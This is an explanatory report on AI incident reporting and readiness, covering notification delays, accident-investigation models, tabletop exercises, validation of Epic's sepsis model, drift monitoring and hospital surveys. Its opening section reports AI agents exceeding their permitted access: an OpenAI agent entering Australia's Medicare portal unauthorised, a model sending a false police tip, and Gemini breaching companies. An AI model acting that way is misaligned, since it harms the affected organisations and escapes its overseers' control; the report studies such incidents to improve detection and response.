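The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. The bill would not cover a hospital's supplier unless that supplier also sold enough AI to the military.

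### The Medicare portal and the 84 days

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to its Medicare portal, and the agency learned of this 84 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | Unauthorised access to the portal | 0 |
| August | Discovery | 44 to 74 |
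| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Australia | 84 |
| 6 October | Australian parliamentarians hear testimony about the case | 110 |

Most of the delay came before discovery, which took at least 44 days. Notification took another 10 to 40 days. Better monitoring might have led to earlier discovery, and a rule about when to warn an affected organisation might have led to faster notification.

OpenAI was in the best position to recognise what was happening, because a developer can record what its agents do and which outside systems they contact. If somebody had checked those contacts against the list of systems the agent was supposed to use, a government health portal should have stood out on the first day. A developer that kept complete logs but read them only after a problem elsewhere would have had the evidence in June without knowing it.

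A portal's operator, in this case Services Australia, can see requests arriving and how its own system responds, which the developer often cannot. But unusual requests are not labelled as an AI company's test, so even an attentive analyst might have attributed them to a criminal, a faulty program or a confused customer. The public dates do not show whether anything in the portal's logs looked unusual enough to investigate.

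The company may have spent some of the time after the discovery establishing which systems the agent had reached and what it had done there. A company has good reason to avoid sending a false alarm to a foreign government, but in a short first warning it can give the date and the system concerned, ask the other side to keep its logs, and promise details later. This would let both organisations investigate at once.

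Keeping logs was urgent because organisations typically delete them after 90 days, according to TechRadar. If Services Australia did the same, it would have lost its records of 18 June on 16 September, six days after the notification and well before the testimony. In other incidents, notice could have come after the logs were deleted. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia that went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies.

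A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Article 73 did not apply, since the agent was under development and the harm was outside Europe. If OpenAI had faced a similar two-day limit, counted from discovery, Services Australia would have heard between early August and 2 September, 8 to 38 days sooner than it did. At least the first 44 days would have passed as they did, because a deadline counted from discovery gives a company no reason to discover an incident earlier.

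### What aviation investigators could teach

Parliamentarians can demand answers in public, but they seldom have the time or expertise to reconstruct what a piece of software did. In aviation, specialist agencies such as the NTSB investigate accidents. Under international rules, the only purpose of these investigations is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The aircraft's manufacturer and the airline contribute expertise but do not write the conclusions.

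The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash shows that independent investigation can work for automated systems. If Uber had investigated alone, it would have had an obvious incentive to blame the operator's phone use and look no further.

Some accident investigation practices would carry over easily to AI. A country could give an independent body the power to obtain logs and interview staff after a serious AI incident, and require it to publish its findings. Investigators would also need a preserved copy of the model, since an AI system leaves no physical wreckage to examine. Finding independent experts would be harder, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them. The same model may also fail in both a hospital and a power company, which usually answer to different authorities. A shared technical team that assists existing investigators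 might be more practical than a new agency for every kind of AI accident.

Near misses need a separate system because there are too many to investigate each one fully. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain for much the same reason. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn other airlines.

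The US aviation regulator then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976, partly because pilots did not want to confess to the regulator that could suspend their licences. Staff remove names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

A hospital could easily repeat United's mistake. If it finds that its software misses bleeds on images from one brand of scanner, it may warn its own radiologists but not other hospitals that use the same scanner and software. An article in Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record for incidents with AI agents. It would list the agent's task and tools, what the agent did beyond the task, how staff detected and contained this, any effects on others, and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate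 observations from theories about the agent's intentions. For hospitals and utilities, the record should include the software version and whether the overseer noticed the problem.

NIST is not a regulator, so it could play a part similar to NASA's. The agencies invite developers to send reports of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA after they have met their legal duties. But voluntary guidance cannot guarantee protection from penalties. National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that the results can be kept confidential in court. This is normal legal advice, but a company that follows it may be reluctant to share the most useful parts of its report.

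Because willingness to report varies, even a successful reporting scheme would not show how often AI systems fail. It would be useful mainly for warning other users of the same product.

### What exercises have tested

In 2024 CISA and its industry partners held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. More than 50 specialists attended the first, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that this exercise covered events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or connected systems, and are serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists aims that include examining companies' response procedures and finding opportunities to share information.

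ExecutiveGov describes the main product, a 33-page playbook with a checklist for sharing information. CISA has also published scenarios for other organisations to use. These resources are practical, but they do not measure how quickly participants recognised an incident or whether they made the right decisions. The exercises were also about cybersecurity, so they offer little evidence on faults that occur without an attacker.

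In-Q-Tel's 60-minute role-play covers more kinds of failure. Participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting, and can discover, for example, that two managers each expect the other to stop the system. The exercise does not test whether the shutdown switch works or whether night staff can keep up without the software.

Participants at the NIST workshop recommended more exercises on AI agent failures, which will need clear criteria for success. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, a commentary on cybersecurity, gives the example of an analyst who detects an intruder but does not know who may disable the account. It recommends recording how long each decision takes, whether it contains the threat and how it affects the service. The organisation should then assign each correction to someone and test whether it worked.

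An exercise on AI faults should also conceal what kind of incident it is. If the invitation says "AI incident", nobody will spend an hour checking the sensor, as staff might in a real incident. The water company could instead simulate falling chlorine levels on an ordinary night shift and see whom the operator calls.

Suppose the plant's tank holds enough good water for two hours. In the exercise, the operator notices the problem after 25 minutes. Maintenance and security take another 90 minutes to rule out their own explanations and contact the process engineer, who has the software switched off 10 minutes later. By then 125 minutes have passed, and badly treated water has been leaving the tank for five minutes. The operator could have stopped the software herself, but she did not suspect it because the sensor seemed the obvious cause. A faster way to switch off the software would save a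 few minutes at most. The company would save far more time by requiring her to return to the old dosing method whenever a hand test finds low chlorine, whatever the cause appears to be.

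## How prepared organisations are

In the water company's exercise, trainers would see how quickly staff respond when the dosing software gives bad advice. Before anyone relies on the software, the company should also run it on its own plant's records to estimate how often to expect bad advice. Much of the published evidence on such tests comes from hospitals, partly because hundreds of them adopted a sepsis model before researchers had properly evaluated it.

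### Testing an AI system on local data

A vendor's accuracy figures depend on the patients, equipment and habits of the places where the vendor tested its product. Local validation means testing the product on data from the place that will use it. A hospital can start with past records, since it already knows which of those patients became ill. It can then run a silent trial, in which the software scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. El Arab and colleagues class both methods as evaluation that is close to real use but comes before full activation.

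A silent trial can reveal problems that don't show up in old records. For example, a blood result may appear in the finished record but have reached the ward three hours too late to be used in the prediction. The hospital can also count the alerts each nurse would have received and set the alert threshold at a level the ward can cope with.

Hospitals should be suspicious of AI models with perfect reported accuracy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, Marathe, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reviewed a study of six Malaysian hospitals in which two models for predicting medical devices' maintenance needs were reportedly 100 percent accurate. They considered this implausible without a test on outside data, because the models may have fitted quirks of their training data.

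### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

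Researchers often judge such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model would have 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019.

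| Measure | Result at Michigan |
| --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Hospitalisations with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases it flagged in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model caught a third of the cases, but it was less useful than that figure suggests because doctors had already treated most of those patients in time. Staff would have had to examine about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

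Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's developers used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned, in part, to predict what doctors already suspected. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, considered Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

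Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more cases. Tests elsewhere, including one in two county emergency departments (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*), also found that the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it.

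### What changed in the second version

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations were using the new version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of the new version so far. They studied 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to local data.

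| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. But the sites needed very different thresholds. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases, and it could have found this out only by testing locally.

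The last column shows another reason to test locally. The model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 percent of all cases. A hospital with a faster laboratory would exclude fewer cases.

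A hospital may keep using a model after a bad result. Michigan was still using the old version for live alerts before it introduced the new one in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their findings. It may have had good reasons, as Wong and colleagues explain that all four health systems depended on the models for patient care and so could not turn off alerts from both versions to compare them.

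The result also depends on how the scores are counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) tested the new version on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Counting each hospitalisation once, by its highest relevant score, gave an AUC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for each true one. Judging the scores hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, gave an AUC of 0.62 and about 24 false alerts for each true one.

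Hospitals often mute repeat alerts so that staff do not start ignoring alerts, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. The hospitals in their study had not adjusted the model to local data, and doing so might have improved all of these figures. Even so, hospitals should test alerts as nurses will receive them, including any muting.

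Neither study tested whether the new version saves lives.

### Watching for drift

Local validation measures how well a model performs at the time of the test. To detect drift afterwards, a hospital can monitor the data that go into the model, the number of alerts and the share of sepsis cases it catches. Changes in the first two show up within days. For example, a laboratory might start reporting a result in different units, and alerts might double overnight. The share of cases caught is more informative but takes longer to measure, because the hospital first has to establish who had sepsis.

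Small hospitals have more difficulty detecting drift in a model's performance because they see fewer cases. Suppose a model normally catches 60 percent of cases and drift reduces this to 50 percent. A large hospital with 100 cases a month investigates whenever the model catches 50 or fewer, while a small hospital with 25 cases a month investigates at 10 or fewer.

| | Large hospital | Small hospital |
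| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of noticing the drift in a given month | 54% | 21% |
| Average time until somebody notices | About 2 months | About 5 months |

The small hospital could pool its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same model, but the average might then hide a fault at one site.

The model can also change the data that the hospital uses to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and a doctor had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. But all four health systems were replacing one sepsis alert with another, and the effect is likely to be larger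 in a hospital that introduces its first.

### What US hospitals report

The best-known study of how many hospitals do such checks is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), which used 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. Healthcare Dive reports that 65 percent of these hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

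Chang and colleagues, whose federal figures on AI use come from the same annual survey, also report results for 2024. The percentages below are for hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Check | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
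| Monitoring after launch, at least some models | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitoring after launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 44 percent probably counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models for bias, because it matches the federal figure for those hospitals in 2023. Comparing it with the 74 percent for 2024 would therefore probably exaggerate how quickly testing spread. On the narrower measure, the share rose from 44 to 57 percent. This is progress, but about four in ten hospitals with predictive AI still did not report monitoring most of their models.

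In 2024, only about 3 percent of hospitals said they did not check their models' accuracy, and about 3 percent said they did not monitor them. Another 15 percent answered "don't know" about accuracy, and 18 percent did so about monitoring. The person answering was usually the chief information officer or someone else who knew the hospital's software well. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors a model, a nurse who doubts the model may have trouble finding someone to tell.

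Two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and 60 percent held department heads accountable for evaluating it. Three-quarters named more than one accountable group, and about a quarter named four, so here too each group may leave the evaluation to another.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local testing of predictive models was more common in hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system or had developed their own models. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, a lack of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires testing as possible reasons for skipping it. A small hospital that buys a finished product therefore depends most on the vendor's figures and is least able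 to check them. Rural hospitals were less likely to use predictive models, which limits the harm.

The 2024 figures are the latest the federal government has published in this series. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept the AI questions in this year's survey, so newer figures should follow.

### Why the true figures may be lower

These percentages are self-reported, and nobody inspected the tests. Two hospitals could both say they had evaluated a model even if one compared its predictions with a year of its own patient data and the other looked at 50 records before launch. People also tend to describe their employer favourably, especially when they know which answer is expected.

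Selection bias is a separate problem that arises when the organisations that answer a survey differ from those that do not. The weighting that Chang and colleagues used cannot correct for differences in how seriously hospitals take AI. About half of the hospitals responded. If 82 percent of those tested for accuracy but only 60 percent of the others did, the figure for all hospitals would be about 71 percent.

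### A survey of safety-critical workplaces

Both problems are more serious in a 2026 survey that covers energy, logistics, water treatment and other sectors. Lawal, Koppel and Putans (2026), in *AI Governance for Safe Rural Automation*, recruited people through professional networks and asked them to pass the questionnaire on. Of the 227 people who started it, 127 from 18 countries gave usable answers. In their organisations:

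- 90 percent of those who answered the question reported measures to teach staff about AI
- 87 percent reported human oversight
- 83 percent reported monitoring and reporting

These figures are remarkably high and may not describe safety-critical organisations in general. People who work on AI governance were probably more likely to take part, and some respondents worked in fields such as education, law and finance. Lawal and colleagues did not ask for employers' names, so several answers could describe the same company. Only 107 people answered the question on oversight. If the other 20 skipped it because their organisations had none, the share with oversight would fall from 87 to 73 percent.

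Lawal and colleagues also found that organisations inside the European Union were more likely than those outside it to report AI training and registration of high-risk systems. However, they count 38 respondents from the EU and report that 97.8 percent of EU organisations had AI training, a percentage that is impossible with fewer than 45 answers. The comparison is unreliable until they explain this discrepancy.

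They acknowledge a deeper limit in their questionnaire, which recorded how organisations say they govern AI (Hollnagel's "work as imagined"). It had no questions about how staff override a system in an abnormal situation or how an incident had changed the work. An organisation could therefore have given its oversight the top rating even if its night-shift staff had never switched a system off.

Evidence on utilities and transport operators alone is thinner still, and the European statistics on AI use do not cover safeguards.

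### How organisations score their readiness

An organisation can assess its preparedness in detail by comparing itself with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, monitor its AI systems, audit how it manages AI and correct any problems it finds. In a gap analysis, reviewers check each requirement and record which ones the organisation does not yet meet.

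Ranjbar and colleagues published such an analysis for hospital AI in Norway in 2024. According to Marathe and colleagues' summary, the main obstacles were scattered data and technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old software that make later changes more expensive. Managers can use these findings to decide where to spend money. A total score would be less useful, because a hospital that met 19 of 20 requirements would score 95 percent even if the one it missed was a way to work without the software.

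Hospital accreditation is a second route to preparedness. Inspectors from an outside body already check whether a hospital plans for risks, trains its staff and acts on its own data. *How hospital accreditation requirements bridge enablers for AI readiness* (Bellei, Debon and colleagues, 2026) compares the manual of Brazil's national accreditation organisation with a published list of factors that help or hinder AI in hospitals, and finds many overlaps. For instance, the manual requires a plan for identifying and treating risks, and the committee responsible for that plan could also monitor AI systems for drift.

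This argument is reasonable, but it comes from reading documents, not from observing hospitals. The manual was not written with AI in mind, and Bellei and colleagues acknowledge that accreditation does not guarantee success with AI. ARCH-AI, a more specific scheme from the American College of Radiology, requires radiology departments to test AI products locally before use, monitor them afterwards and keep physicians in charge.

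RAND Europe and the AI Security Institute are developing indicators for infrastructure within a framework that distinguishes three things. The questions below apply the framework to a water company.

| Dimension | What it covers | A question for the water company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | How much the organisation uses and depends on AI | How many plants would have to change their dosing method if the software stopped today? |
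| Sources of fragility | Conditions that make disruption more likely, such as dependence on one vendor or fading skills | How many operators have set a dose without the software this year? |
| Maturity of safeguards | How well developed the measures to manage and mitigate failures are | When did a night shift last practise the changeover, and how long did it take? |

A single score would hide these differences. A company with weak safeguards may face little risk if it uses AI only to predict when pumps need maintenance, while a company with much better safeguards may face more because it depends on AI at every plant.

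The framework could also reveal risks that no company can see alone. Suppose eight of ten water companies in a region buy dosing software from the same vendor. Each may have a good fallback that relies on borrowing staff from its neighbours. If an update breaks the software at all eight on the same morning, none of them will have staff to lend. A regulator with figures on exposure from all ten could notice this risk in advance.

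RAND Europe is building the framework through interviews, surveys and workshops. Its work covers energy and water, with some analysis of food and telecommunications. The project description contains no results yet, so it is unclear how British utilities would score.

### Policies, practice and measured results

Readiness scores often combine very different kinds of evidence about how an organisation will perform when something goes wrong. For example, a written policy, a rehearsal and a measured result may each earn a tick. The results in this table are invented examples for a hospital.

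| | It has a policy | It has practised | It has measured a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local validation | The rules require a test before launch | Staff ran the test | The model caught 60 percent of cases among local patients |
| Drift | A committee is responsible | It met last month and looked at the figures | It noticed a deliberately planted fall in accuracy within six weeks |
| Stopping the system | Nurses have permission to switch it off | A night shift has rehearsed it | The shift switched it off within four minutes |
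| Fallback | There is a written plan | Staff have worked a shift without the software | They handled 80 percent of the usual patients with no more errors |

The survey by Lawal and colleagues mostly covers policies. The American hospital surveys go further by recording whether hospitals have evaluated their models, but they do not record the results. The sepsis studies measured the model's accuracy, but not how well staff would manage without it. Michigan's experience also shows that a hospital needs to decide how it will respond to a measured result, for example by setting a minimum accuracy below which it will stop using the model.

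### Do readiness scores predict performance in an incident?

There is only very weak evidence that organisations with high scores cope better when an AI system fails, and the same is true of Hollnagel's ratings. Bellei and colleagues leave the comparison of accredited and other hospitals to future research. Marathe and colleagues found 23 studies on AI in hospital quality and accreditation. Only ten were hospital-based, and the 23 included little high-quality comparative evidence. The surveys of nurses' safety culture are also inconclusive on this question.

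Even if accredited hospitals did cope better, accreditation might not be the reason. Hospitals with more money and better managers are probably more likely to seek accreditation, and would have done better anyway. Researchers could reduce this problem by following the same hospitals before and after accreditation.

Because serious incidents are rare, researchers would probably have to use drills. They could score a group of hospitals on preparedness, then run the same unannounced AI failure in each. Observers who do not know the scores would record how long staff took to notice the fault, stop the system and restore a safe level of service. With about 85 hospitals, the researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between score and performance.

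A correlation of that size would account for only 9 percent of the variation between hospitals. A regulator could use the scores to decide which hospitals to inspect first, but they would be a poor guide to whether a given hospital would cope.
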